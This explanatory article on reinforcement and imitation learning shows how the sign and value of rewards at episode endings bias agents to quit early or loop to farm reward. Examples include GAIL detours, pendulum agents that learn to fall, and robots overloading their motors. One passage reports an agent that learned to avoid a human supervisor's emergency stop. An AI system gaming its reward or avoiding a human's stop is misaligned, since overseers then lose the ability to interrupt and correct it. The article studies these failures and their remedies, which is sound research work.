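In every case so far, a person wrote the rewards, but in *imitation learning* the agent instead gets recordings of an expert and has to learn to behave the same way. It can still learn to end its episodes early, because some of these methods construct their own reward using a formula that fixes its sign. The designer may have chosen that formula without thinking about how episodes end.

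### A reward for passing as the expert

The simplest approach, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's move in each recorded state. Its small errors add up over an episode and lead the agent into states that the recordings don't cover. *Adversarial imitation learning* lets the agent practise in the task itself, and a second network, the *discriminator*, supplies the reward. The best-known method is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. Training repeats a short cycle:

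1. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy.
2. The discriminator learns to tell the agent's moves from the expert's. For each state and move, it outputs D, the probability that the move came from the expert.
3. The agent receives a reward for each of its moves, which is higher the higher D is, and updates its policy.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the agent's reward becomes harder to obtain as the discriminator improves, while a better agent makes moves that are harder to distinguish from the expert's. If the agent copies the expert perfectly, the discriminator's output, D, settles at 0.5.

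The designer still has to choose the formula that turns D into a reward. Three are common, and the third comes from a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL):

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

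(Some papers, including the original GAIL paper, use D for the probability that the move came from the agent, so their formulas look reversed.)

All three formulas rise with D, so they rank single moves in the same order. If every episode had the same length, any of them would encourage the agent to behave like the expert. But under the zero-value convention, their signs matter. The first formula is never negative, so it works like a bonus for surviving, whatever the discriminator has learned. The second is never positive, so it works like a penalty for each step.

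The AIRL reward can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative early in training, when an unskilled agent is easy to tell from an expert. At D = 0.1, each move loses the agent 2.2 points. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to finish early at this stage instead of imitating the expert. This penalty would shrink if the agent became more like the expert, but an agent that keeps ending its episodes early gets little practice, like the wolf.

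### A detour that beats the expert's route

Kostrikov and colleagues use a three-state example to show the effect of positive rewards. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent can also step back from state 2 to state 1. Suppose it does this once in every episode, moving 1→2→1→2→goal.

The best possible discriminator sets D to the expert's share of a move divided by the sum of the expert's and the agent's shares. With the formula −log(1 − D), this gives:

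| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of agent's moves | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2→1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2→goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78. The route with the detour has a return of 0.693 + 0 + 0.9801 × 0.693 + 0.9703 × 1.099 = 2.44. The step back gives no reward, but the detour lets the agent collect the reward for 1→2 twice and delays the goal reward by only two steps.

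The direct route wins only if

reward for 1→2 < (1 − γ²)/γ × reward for 2→goal.

At γ = 0.99 the factor on the right is 0.0201, so the direct route would give the higher return only if the reward for 1→2 were below 0.022, and it is about 31 times that. With these rewards, γ would have to be below 0.73 for the direct route to give the higher return, far lower than the values most designers use. Kostrikov and colleagues give the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same number, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.

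Further training of the discriminator usually doesn't correct this. If the agent circles forever, it never makes the final move, so D for that move approaches 1 and its reward grows without limit. But finishing beats one more lap only once that reward exceeds 34.5, which requires D to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, and programs usually cap the reward well before that. The agent would also leave the expert's route if it began there. With D at 0.5 for both of the expert's moves, finishing from state 2 gives a reward of 0.69, while going round once more before finishing gives 1.37.

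Longer routes have the same problem. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) consider a discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for each of the expert's moves and nothing for any other move. They calculate that when γ is above 0.618, an agent does better by following the expert almost to the goal and then looping forever than by reaching it.

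### When quitting beats carrying on

In the opposite case, the goal is replaced by a pit, and the expert walks back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever. The reward is now log D. If the agent copies the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 and each move gives a reward of −0.693, which adds up to −69.3. If the discriminator assigns a 99% probability that a step into the pit came from the agent, the reward for that step is −4.6, and everything after it counts as zero. Quitting therefore scores almost 65 points higher than copying the expert, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the step as one the expert would never take. Quitting would be the worse choice only if D for that step were below about 10⁻³⁰.

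The agent has less incentive to end the episode early when the expert finishes quickly. In a task with a goal and the same penalties per move, following the expert's route scores higher than quitting if the route takes six moves or fewer, and lower if it takes more.

### A learned reward after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by letting the discriminator set the reward for the absorbing state as well. They add one number to the description of every state, which is 0 before the episode ends and 1 afterward. Once the episode is over, they set all the other numbers to 0. They then append the absorbing state to the expert's recordings and the agent's episodes, so that the discriminator can learn whether the expert ends episodes.

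In the example with the goal, the expert also ends up in the absorbing state. If the agent copies it perfectly, D is 0.5 there too, so the agent receives a reward of 0.69 at every step, before and after the goal. The direct route then has a return of 69.3, compared with 68.6 for a route with one detour and 34.8 for circling forever. In the example with the pit, the expert never reaches the absorbing state. If D is 0.01 there, the agent receives a reward of −4.6 at each step after the fall. Falling then has a return of about −460, compared with −69.3 for carrying on.

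The value of the absorbing state can be calculated directly as r/(1 − γ), but Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable in practice than bootstrapping. Separately, their complete method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, reuses old experience, so it needs only about a tenth as many interactions with the task.

They tested the remedy on a simulated Kuka robot arm with three blocks on a table. One task was to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and another was to push one block next to a second. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied the demonstrations. With −log(1 − D) and no reward for the absorbing state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. With a learned reward for that state, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

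### Good scores with no expert at all

A reward bias can also improve scores if it suits the task. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Their discriminator had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every move, so the reward was a constant 0.69 per step. The agent could collect more reward only by staying upright longer, and learning to do that is a good part of the task. Without any expert data, it scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

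Jena and colleagues found the same effect with a negative reward. In a small grid world where episodes end only at a goal square, an agent trained with a constant reward of log 0.5 (about −0.69) per step reached the goal in every test episode.

These results cast doubt on many reported successes of imitation learning, because an agent may score well on a popular benchmark without imitating anyone. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) examined this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, as part of a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of their ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones are associated with better behaviour. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other reward formulas, but the advantage disappeared when the absorbing state had a learned reward. Orsini and colleagues conclude that reward bias had been responsible for much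 of the learning.

### A pair of tests for both biases

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a set of small diagnostic tasks, two of which separate imitation from a bias toward ending or prolonging the episode. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until the episode stops after ten steps, or move from the second state to a third and end the episode early. Every state gives +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the expert stays, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the expert leaves as soon as possible. The imitating agents see the expert's moves but not these rewards, which are used only to score them. An agent that really learns from the moves should pass both tests.

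Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of GAIL, each with 15 random seeds. Two of them, from the libraries *imitation* and Stable Baselines, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third, written by Justin Fu, did the reverse. A researcher who tried only one task and one implementation could have concluded either that GAIL works perfectly or that it doesn't work at all.

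A method that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of behaviours also failed, but erratically, with some runs matching the expert and others doing no better than random. The implementation compared segments of equal length and ignored that some led to an early end. Every segment therefore earned the same reward, and the comparisons contained no information. The agent kept whatever reward its network had started with, so chance determined whether it stayed or left.

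The documentation of the imitation library warns against environments whose episodes vary in length, under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". If every episode runs for a fixed number of steps, the agent can't gain anything by trying to end an episode early or prolong it.

### Several ways to end an episode

Jena and colleagues object that a learned reward for the absorbing state doesn't help the agent choose between endings. Kostrikov and colleagues' method replaces the description of the final state with zeros, so the absorbing state looks the same after a success and after a failure. For example, a room might have four doors, where opening any door ends the episode but only the red one counts as a success. The expert always ends in the absorbing state, and so does an agent that opens the wrong door. With −log(1 − D) and D at 0.5, the absorbing state is worth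 69.3 either way. The discriminator can still give a lower reward for opening the wrong door, but this lowers the total by at most 0.69, or 1%, and a small error in the agent's estimates could hide the difference.

They propose instead to leave the absorbing state's reward at zero and use the AIRL formula, log D − log(1 − D), for the other rewards. They call this reward *neutral* because it can be positive or negative. They argue that if each of the expert's moves earns +R and any other move earns −R, an agent gains almost nothing by looping and gives up positive rewards by ending the episode early.

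They compared the methods on five grid-world tasks. Two of these can end only at the goal: Empty, a bare room, and DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. The other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor is the room with four doors, RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, even if it hasn't opened the red one first, and DistShift has lava next to the route. The share of successful test episodes was:

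| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log 0.5, no expert data | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The learned absorbing reward did worst on GoToDoor, as the objection predicts. Its 26% there is about what an agent would score by opening whichever door is nearest. But it also fell short on DoorKey, which has only one ending, and Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which doesn't reuse old experience. The neutral reward's lead over plain log D is also small. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so 97% and 93% differ by about two episodes out of 60.

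The argument for the neutral reward also has a gap. It shows that an agent able to make the expert's moves should make them, but an agent early in training can't yet do that. If nearly all its moves earn −R, it gets the highest total reward by ending the episode immediately. Kostrikov and colleagues had described this negative early phase for the same formula two years earlier.

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, obtained results that fit this explanation. Wang trained simulated robots with GAIL and scored them on a scale where about 1 matches the expert:

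| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| log D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Neutral | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The first three robots can end an episode early by failing, and the neutral reward did no better on them than the purely negative one. HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, and all three formulas worked there. On a two-legged walker task, the neutral reward scored 0.3 with one learning algorithm and did very well with another, which suggests that the problem comes from how the agent learns, not from which policy is best.

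Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people think, but the tasks can't establish this because the expert stays alive in most of them. A positive reward also wasn't always enough to produce a good score. An agent trained with a reward formula whose values lie between 1 and 2.7 scored 0.0 on Ant, perhaps because the formula gives almost as much reward for bad moves as for good ones.

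Orsini and colleagues' study suggests combining the two remedies. When they used a learned reward for the absorbing state, the AIRL formula did best in every task with demonstrations from a trained program, but −log(1 − D) did better with human demonstrations.

### What newer methods do with the ending

Since then, researchers have increasingly set the value of the ending on purpose, and some distinguish between kinds of ending. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) worked on methods that learn action values directly from the demonstrations, without a discriminator. IQ-Learn, an earlier method of this type, had kept the absorbing state's value at zero. LS-IQ instead gives the absorbing state the highest possible reward when the ending comes from the expert's data and the lowest when it comes from the agent's, then multiplies that reward by 1/(1 − γ) to get the state's value. In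 a toy task, a point had to reach the middle of a field without touching a red zone that ended the episode, which the expert never touched. The agent reached the middle reliably with LS-IQ's rule but not with IQ-Learn's.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) had trouble with this rule in *RAPID*, where they trained a drone to fly fast between obstacles. Episodes ended when the drone reached the goal or collided with something. The two absorbing rewards were initially +2 and −2 per step, so with γ = 0.99 an ending could be worth anything from 200 to −200. Training was unstable because the agent received high rewards for endings even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle. Kim and colleagues lowered the +2 to 0 and kept the −2. They also calculated the value of the absorbing state directly, which they found more stable than bootstrapping, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues had found the opposite.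 In the densest simulated forest, their drone flew 40 metres on average, compared with 19 for one trained with the original LS-IQ rule. The two drones had the same network and settings, but because Kim and colleagues made both changes together, the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

*TW-CRL* (2025) answers Jena and colleagues' objection more directly by sorting endings into "goal states" and "trap states" before learning a reward. This requires knowing whether each episode succeeded. If the task doesn't indicate this, the method sorts episodes by whether their total reward exceeds a threshold, so someone still has to supply a reward.

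Giving terminal states a value of zero can also do harm when a person ends the episode. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervises an agent and can trigger an emergency stop. When the program treated the stop as a terminal state, the agent learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate collapsed, even though the stop carried no penalty.

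Bias isn't always clearly to blame. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a GAIL agent for the table game Klask that drifts passively towards the centre and, more often than a behavioural-cloning agent, ends play by dropping its peg into a goal hole. The discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time, so its output D was probably close to 0.5 for most moves and the reward nearly constant. The reward's sign matters most when the reward is nearly constant, but the discriminator may also have relied on irrelevant differences in how large the movements were. Retraining the agent with a different value for the terminal state would help separate the two explanations.

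Some designers now use termination bias deliberately. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, improved pi-0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots, with a reward learned from demonstrations. In their simulated tasks, only success triggers the absorbing state, so positive rewards would encourage the robot to put off finishing. They therefore subtract the highest reward found in the demonstrations from every reward and clip the result so that it is always negative. On a threading task, the success rate rose from 14% to 92%, though that gain came from the learned reward as a whole, not just its sign. Negative rewards are safe here because the robot can stop them only by succeeding. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the same rewards would give a robot that struggled with the task an incentive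 to drop it.

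## A balancing task in which negative rewards teach the agent to fall

Like Scherer and colleagues, Kobayashi made every reward negative, but in a task where failure ends the episode. The task is to balance a double pendulum, which consists of two poles, one hinged on top of the other, mounted on a cart that moves along a rail. The agent pushes the cart left or right to keep both poles upright. The episode ends when the tip of the upper pole drops to a height of 1 metre, or after 1,000 steps.

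In Gymnasium's *Inverted Double Pendulum*, the agent earns 10 points per step minus two penalties, one for the tip's distance from a target point and one for fast movement, according to the task's documentation. Kobayashi trained agents on these rewards, which are positive, and on a second version with 10 subtracted from each, which makes them negative. One learning algorithm was based on PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, and the other on SAC, which learns the values of actions and shifts its policy towards those with high values. Each ran for 2,000 episodes with each of 12 random seeds. The scores below are the original points averaged over the 12 runs, whichever rewards the agent trained on.

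With the zero-value convention, the PPO-based learner scored 5,500.9 after training on positive rewards and 35.6 after training on negative ones. The SAC-based learner scored 8,662.3 and 35.5.

### Four steps to the floor

Under the reward formula, an agent's score indicates how long it stayed up. The target point is 2 metres high, but the upright poles reach only 1.2 metres, so even a perfectly balanced agent loses 0.8² = 0.64 points per step and earns 9.36. A full episode is therefore worth about 9,360, and the best agents in the study came within two points of that. A score of 35.6 equals four steps at 8.9 points each, so the agents trained on negative rewards fell almost immediately.

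They also fell in almost the same way every time, with a standard deviation across the 12 runs of 0.1 for one learner and 0.0 for the other. With positive rewards, the PPO-based learner had a standard deviation of 4,085.7, which suggests that it balanced for the whole episode in some runs and never learned to in others.

Such uniform results suggest that the agents had found the best policy, and the scores support this. The 10 points per step are a survival bonus, so subtracting 10 from each step's reward leaves only the penalties. Perfect balance then scores −640 over a full episode, while the four-step fall scores 35.6 − 40 = −4.4. With discounting at 0.99, balancing scores about −64, still far worse than falling. Kobayashi writes that these agents failed to learn the optimal policy, but that claim relies on the mistaken assumption that an offset leaves the best policy unchanged.

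If Kobayashi had subtracted 9 points instead of 10, balancing would have been the best policy again, with a full episode scoring about 360 and the quick fall scoring −0.4.

The version of the task that Kobayashi used also gave the bonus on the step in which the pendulum fell, which Gymnasium later corrected as a bug. The correction would have lowered the value of falling by 10 points, to −14.4, but falling would still have been the best policy. In a second simulator, PyBullet, the agents trained on negative rewards scored about 140. No step there gives more than 10 points, so they lasted roughly 15 steps.

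### The opposite offset in a reaching task

Kobayashi also trained a simulated arm to move its tip to a target. In the MuJoCo simulator, this task's rewards are negative to begin with, so Kobayashi added 10 to each for the positive version. This time, the positive rewards did the damage. With the zero-value convention, the PPO-based learner scored −8.6 with negative rewards and −12.0 with positive ones, and the SAC-based learner −6.3 and −15.2. (Scores closer to zero are better.)

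Kobayashi suggests that an arm that has reached its goal keeps exploring because positive rewards make an ending valued at zero seem worse than continuing. That would be survival bias, but in this task the episode ends after 50 steps whether or not the arm reaches the target, so the arm can't prolong it.

A more likely explanation is that the offset made the values harder to learn. At 10 extra points per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the offset adds about 395 points to the return at the start of the episode but only 10 on the last step. The agent doesn't observe the time, so it has to learn a single value for a position that it may reach early or late in the episode. The effect disappeared when Kobayashi let the agents estimate a value beyond the ending, as if the episode continued. The SAC-based learner then scored −6.1 with positive rewards and −7.3 with negative ones.

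### Valuing the ending low on purpose

Kobayashi's remedy changes the value of the ending and leaves the rewards alone. It starts from an absorbing state whose value doesn't have to be zero:

1. The absorbing state pays a fixed but unknown reward per step, which determines its value.
2. The agent passes into the absorbing state gradually. At the last recorded step, only part of the transition arrives there. The rest reaches it one step later, after earning the same reward r again.
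3. Solving the resulting equations eliminates the unknown reward of the absorbing state. What remains is the ordinary target for a step that doesn't end the episode, minus a correction: r + γV(s′) − U.
4. U can be positive or negative, so Kobayashi replaces it with an upper bound that is never negative. The ending therefore never gets a higher target than an ordinary step would.

For γ near 1 and Kobayashi's default settings, the new correction is approximately

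0.12 × (|V(s′) − V(s)| + |r/(1 − γ) − V(s)|).

Both differences are zero if nothing is changing when the episode stops, as when a time limit ends the episode while a pendulum is perfectly balanced. They are large if the episode stops in the middle of a fall.

Take the pendulum with negative rewards and γ = 0.99. Suppose the agent has correctly learned that balancing is worth −64, and that its network also gives −64 for the fallen position, which it has never had a chance to learn about. The step in which the pendulum falls has a reward of about −1. The three ways of treating the ending then give these targets for falling:

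- value of zero: −1
- ending ignored: −1 + 0.99 × (−64) = −64.4
- Kobayashi's correction: −64.4 − 4.4 = −68.8

If the agent gives the terminal state a value of zero, falling looks 63 points better than balancing. If the agent ignores the ending, falling looks slightly worse, but a small estimation error could reverse that. With Kobayashi's correction, falling looks almost 5 points worse.

The gradual passage in step 2 contributes little to this. In the example, the U derived from the equations has a magnitude of at most 0.09 and would raise the target. The 4.4 comes almost entirely from the upper bound, which Kobayashi describes as heuristic. Kobayashi also uses an adjustable setting to halve the correction's strength, and changing that setting to zero gives the version that ignores the ending.

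### Where the remedy works

These are the MuJoCo scores for all three treatments:

| Task, rewards and learner | Zero | Ignored | Low on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, positive, PPO | 5,500.9 | 1,030.8 | 8,002.7 |
| Pendulum, negative, PPO | 35.6 | 61.2 | 6,019.9 |
| Pendulum, positive, SAC | 8,662.3 | 9,357.1 | 9,358.4 |
| Pendulum, negative, SAC | 35.5 | 6,442.9 | 8,132.1 |
| Reaching, positive, PPO | −12.0 | −7.2 | −10.3 |
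| Reaching, negative, PPO | −8.6 | −7.3 | −11.4 |
| Reaching, positive, SAC | −15.2 | −6.1 | −7.2 |
| Reaching, negative, SAC | −6.3 | −7.3 | −8.0 |

The remedy clearly works on the pendulum task with negative rewards. Kobayashi calls its success stable, which is somewhat too strong for the PPO-based learner. That learner's score of 6,019.9 has a standard deviation of 4,171.5, close to what one would expect if eight runs balanced the pendulum throughout and four let it fall immediately.

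Most of the SAC-based learner's improvement comes from no longer valuing the ending at zero. Ignoring the ending raises its score from 35.5 to 6,442.9. The further rise to 8,132.1 is only slightly larger than its standard error, so 12 runs aren't enough to establish that it is real. The PPO-based learner fails if it ignores the ending, even with positive rewards. Kobayashi attributes this difference to how the two learners use the target. The PPO-based learner adjusts its policy directly from the target, so a wrong value after the ending makes the policy updates wrong. SAC also keeps two value estimates and uses the lower one, which may protect it.

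On the reaching task, the remedy scored worse than ignoring the ending in all four comparisons. An arm that is still moving when time runs out receives an unwarranted correction.

Kobayashi also tested CartPole, a single pole on a cart, with a sparse reward. The SAC-based learner scored 66.4 with the remedy, 59.6 with a value of zero and 134.7 when it ignored the ending. Kobayashi suspects that the remedy made the learner explore too much. However, these averages come from very few successes. The remedy's reported mean of 66.4 and standard deviation of 230.1 are possible only if one run scored about 800 and the other eleven scored nothing. A single run also produced the whole zero-value average. With the PPO-based learner, the remedy had the highest average, at 724.9 compared with 496.1 for a value of zero.

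The strongest evidence for the remedy comes from a real robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar. It had to swing as far as possible with all its joints moving together. The reward was always negative, and an episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the terminal state had a value of zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. When training ignored the ending, the robot kept overloading them, because the reward didn't include the current and nothing else discouraged it. Only the robot trained with the remedy learned to swing. Kobayashi ran three trials of each method, which is few for a statistical comparison, but all three methods behaved as the arithmetic predicts.

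### Earlier warnings

Kobayashi claims to be the first to point out that the usual treatment of endings can ruin learning, depending on the rewards. Others had described the problem at least eight years earlier. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), researchers trained simulated robots to walk, with rewards for forward speed and small penalties for effort and hard impacts. Episodes ended when a robot's body sank too low. The researchers added 0.2 points per step for the two-legged robot and 0.05 for the four-legged one because the penalties might otherwise lead to a policy that ends episodes as quickly as possible. A third task, getting up off the floor, had only negative rewards and no bonus, but the paper gives no rule for ending an episode of that task when the robot is low.

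*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) connected the sign of an idealised agent's rewards to whether it seeks death. Two years later, Kostrikov and colleagues described the bias in imitation learning.

The closest forerunner, *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019), also used a pendulum. Hämäläinen and colleagues balanced a single pole with a policy that has only one adjustable number, so they could plot its average penalty at every setting. The policy received penalties for letting the pole lean and for using the motor. Without early endings, the plot had a good solution, which balanced the pole, and a false one, which let it hang down without using the motor. Ending the episode when the pole leaned too far removed the false solution but created another, in which the motor pushed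 the pole over to stop the penalties. Hämäläinen and colleagues warned that earlier papers hadn't emphasised this danger enough.

In their task, the learner could get stuck on falling, but falling was never the best policy, because a pole that stands upright without effort receives no penalty. Kobayashi's pendulum, by contrast, loses 0.64 points per step however well it balances. Kobayashi's additions are a comparison of positive and negative rewards across two learners, and a remedy that doesn't require the designer to adjust the rewards.

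### Paying the agent to stay up

Most designers adjust the rewards. Hämäläinen and colleagues list a survival bonus and a terminal penalty as remedies, but their default recommendation is to convert each cost x into a reward e⁻ˣ. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so there is no bonus or penalty to tune. However, in their tests on the pendulum without early termination, the converted rewards led to slower progress than the original costs.

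A survival bonus can be too small or too large. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step, using ten seeds for each, and left the bonus out when scoring the agents. Walkers trained with a bonus of 1, the simulator's default, scored by far the highest. With no bonus, walkers tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 they balanced without taking a step.

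Without a bonus, the walker may fall because it earns points for forward speed, and falling forward is an easy way to get some, rather than because falling ends the penalties. One could separate the two causes by removing the reward for speed and checking whether the walker still fell, and in which direction.

Even with the default bonus, the agent can settle for standing still. Reda and colleagues also tried a controller in which the agent chooses target angles for the joints instead of forces. Holding one set of angles was enough to keep the walker standing, so the agent could easily collect the bonus without learning to walk. They avoided this by first training the walker from more varied starting poses.

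Designers still use survival bonuses. *Around the World* (2026), which trained a 270-gram four-legged robot, lists a survival reward with a weight of 0.2, compared with 3.0 for following the commanded speed.

### Cutting off negative totals

Another method is to add up each step's rewards and penalties as before, but replace any negative total with zero. If the total is −3, the agent receives 0. No step can then be worse than having ended the episode.

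Robots that learn to walk often need something like this. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once. They released their code as *legged_gym*. Their reward has nine terms and no survival bonus. A robot gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points per second for perfectly tracking the commanded speed and direction, and loses four times the square of its vertical speed. Bobbing at just over 0.6 metres per second therefore cancels the tracking reward, even before the other penalties. An untrained robot's total reward can easily be negative, and the episode ends if its body touches the ground.

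The paper doesn't mention a lower limit on the total reward. However, the *legged robot config* for LeggedGym-Ex, a toolkit derived from legged_gym, has a setting called "only_positive_rewards" that is on by default.

Replacing negative step totals with 0 removes the incentive to fall, but it also hides differences between bad steps. A robot that improves a step's total from −5 to −1 learns nothing, because it receives 0 either way. It can also reduce its penalty by concentrating bad behaviour in a few steps. Two smooth steps worth 1 point each and one violent step worth −10 add up to −8, but they add up to 2 when the −10 is replaced with 0. A survival bonus large enough to make all three steps positive would keep the differences between them, though it would also make standing still more attractive.

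### Ending rewards as a punishment

If an agent expects positive reward from the rest of an episode, a designer can discourage bad behaviour by ending the episode when it occurs, because an ending is worth zero. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ended the episode when a character fell and gave it zero reward for the remaining time. Without these early endings, most of the data from early in training would also have shown characters struggling on the ground, and the network would have spent much of its capacity on them.

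*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to more than 60 limits on a four-legged robot's movements, including limits on the force in each joint and on how hard the feet hit the ground. When the first violation ended all future reward, the trained robots scored zero, because an untrained robot breaks some limit almost constantly and never gets far enough to learn.

CaT makes termination partial. In the usual target, r + γ(1 − d)V(s′), d is either 0 or 1. CaT lets d take any value from 0 to 1 and also multiplies the current reward by 1 − d. The worst violation at each step determines d. For most limits, d grows in proportion to the size of the violation, up to 0.05 early in training and 0.25 later. For a few, such as those against the body or a knee hitting something, d can reach 1. The simulation itself continues, so the robot can learn to recover.

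In simulation on flat ground, with four training runs per method, the robot trained with CaT scored 682.9 and exceeded its joint-force limits 0.5% of the time. A competing method that builds the limits into the learning algorithm scored 593.2 and exceeded them 8% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues then used CaT to train a real robot, which climbed stairs and a high platform.

The method depends on rewards that are never negative. If the future is worth 80 points, the robot loses about 10 of them for a violation with d = 0.125. If the future were worth −80, the robot would gain 10 points from the same violation and learn to break its limits. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume non-negative rewards and note that this loses no generality as long as rewards have a lower bound, presumably because a designer can add a constant. But the size of that constant also determines how many points the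 robot loses for a violation.

*SoloParkour* (2024), which uses CaT to train a robot to cross obstacles, combines all three techniques. It adds a survival bonus of 0.5 points per step, replaces negative totals with zero and treats violations as partial endings. At γ = 0.99, the bonus can raise the discounted value of future rewards by up to 50 points, so each percentage point of d can lower that value by up to half a point more than it would without the bonus.

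## Episodes ended by a time limit

CaT and SoloParkour end an episode because of something the robot did, but many training episodes end only because they reach a time limit. With this kind of ending, a *time-limit cutoff*, a designer might stop a simulated walker after 1,000 steps and restart it so that it doesn't spend hours stuck in one position. Nothing has happened to the walker, but a program that treats all endings alike sets the value of everything after the cutoff to zero, as if the walker had died.

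### What the clock does to a value estimate

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for standing still and can't fall. There is only one state, and with γ = 0.99 its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the agent's estimate is correct, the target on an ordinary step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. On the last step before the cutoff, the program drops the second term, so the target is 1.

The agent can't see the clock, so both targets apply to the same state and the estimate settles between them. In 100-step episodes, 99% of steps have another step after them. The estimate V therefore settles where

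V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V,

which gives 50.3. The result depends on when the clock stops, although the task is the same:

| Steps per episode | Estimate at +1 per step | Estimate at −1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.6 | −33.6 |
| 100 | 50.3 | −50.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | −91.0 |
| No limit | 100 | −100 |

With a reward of −1 per step, the last step before the cutoff has a target of −1, although the true value of the state is −100. The agent therefore learns as if the cutoff ended its penalties.

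The underlying problem is *state aliasing*, in which two situations that need different values look identical to the agent. Here they differ only in the time left. The estimate of 50.3 is wrong whether or not the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the correct value falls from 63.4 at the start of a 100-step episode to 1 at the last step. If it isn't, the correct value is 100 throughout.

### When the error changes behaviour

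Treating a time limit as a terminal state distorts the agent's value estimates, but doesn't by itself teach the agent to destroy itself. Even if the agent values the cutoff more than continuing to play, no action makes it come sooner.

The distortion matters once the agent can also end the episode in some other way. For example, the standing robot might have an exit that gives 60 points and ends the task. Standing is worth 100 points, so the robot should stay. But if it has always stayed in 100-step episodes, it estimates the value of staying at only 50.3, and the exit looks better.

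When the reward at each step is negative, the error discourages self-destruction. At −1 per step, standing forever is worth −100, so a crash with a terminal penalty of 60 is better. An agent that estimates the value of standing at −50.3 will avoid the crash, and correcting the estimate will make crashing attractive. A designer who fixes the handling of time limits in a task with negative rewards could therefore see more crashes, because the faulty estimate left out part of the penalty for standing.

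The error can also vary between states if time runs out more often in some than in others. Pardo and colleagues tested a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 and the limit is 200 steps. Stepping into the goal has a target of −1, and so does any step on which time runs out. A cell the agent was in when time ran out therefore looks as good as one next to the goal, however far away it is.

Their agent used Q-learning with *experience replay*, storing past steps and learning from them repeatedly. As it improved, it reached the limit less often, but the old cutoffs stayed in its memory. Its performance fell quickly as the memory grew. When the program kept the value of the next state at each cutoff, the agent learned much faster, and the size of the memory made almost no difference.

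Some endings that aren't part of the task do depend on the agent's actions. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a tutorial for the Gymnasium library, puts a robot going out of bounds in the same category as a time limit. But a robot can walk out of bounds at any time. If the program assigns that ending a value of zero and penalizes each step, the robot can avoid further penalties by leaving, so termination bias applies in full.

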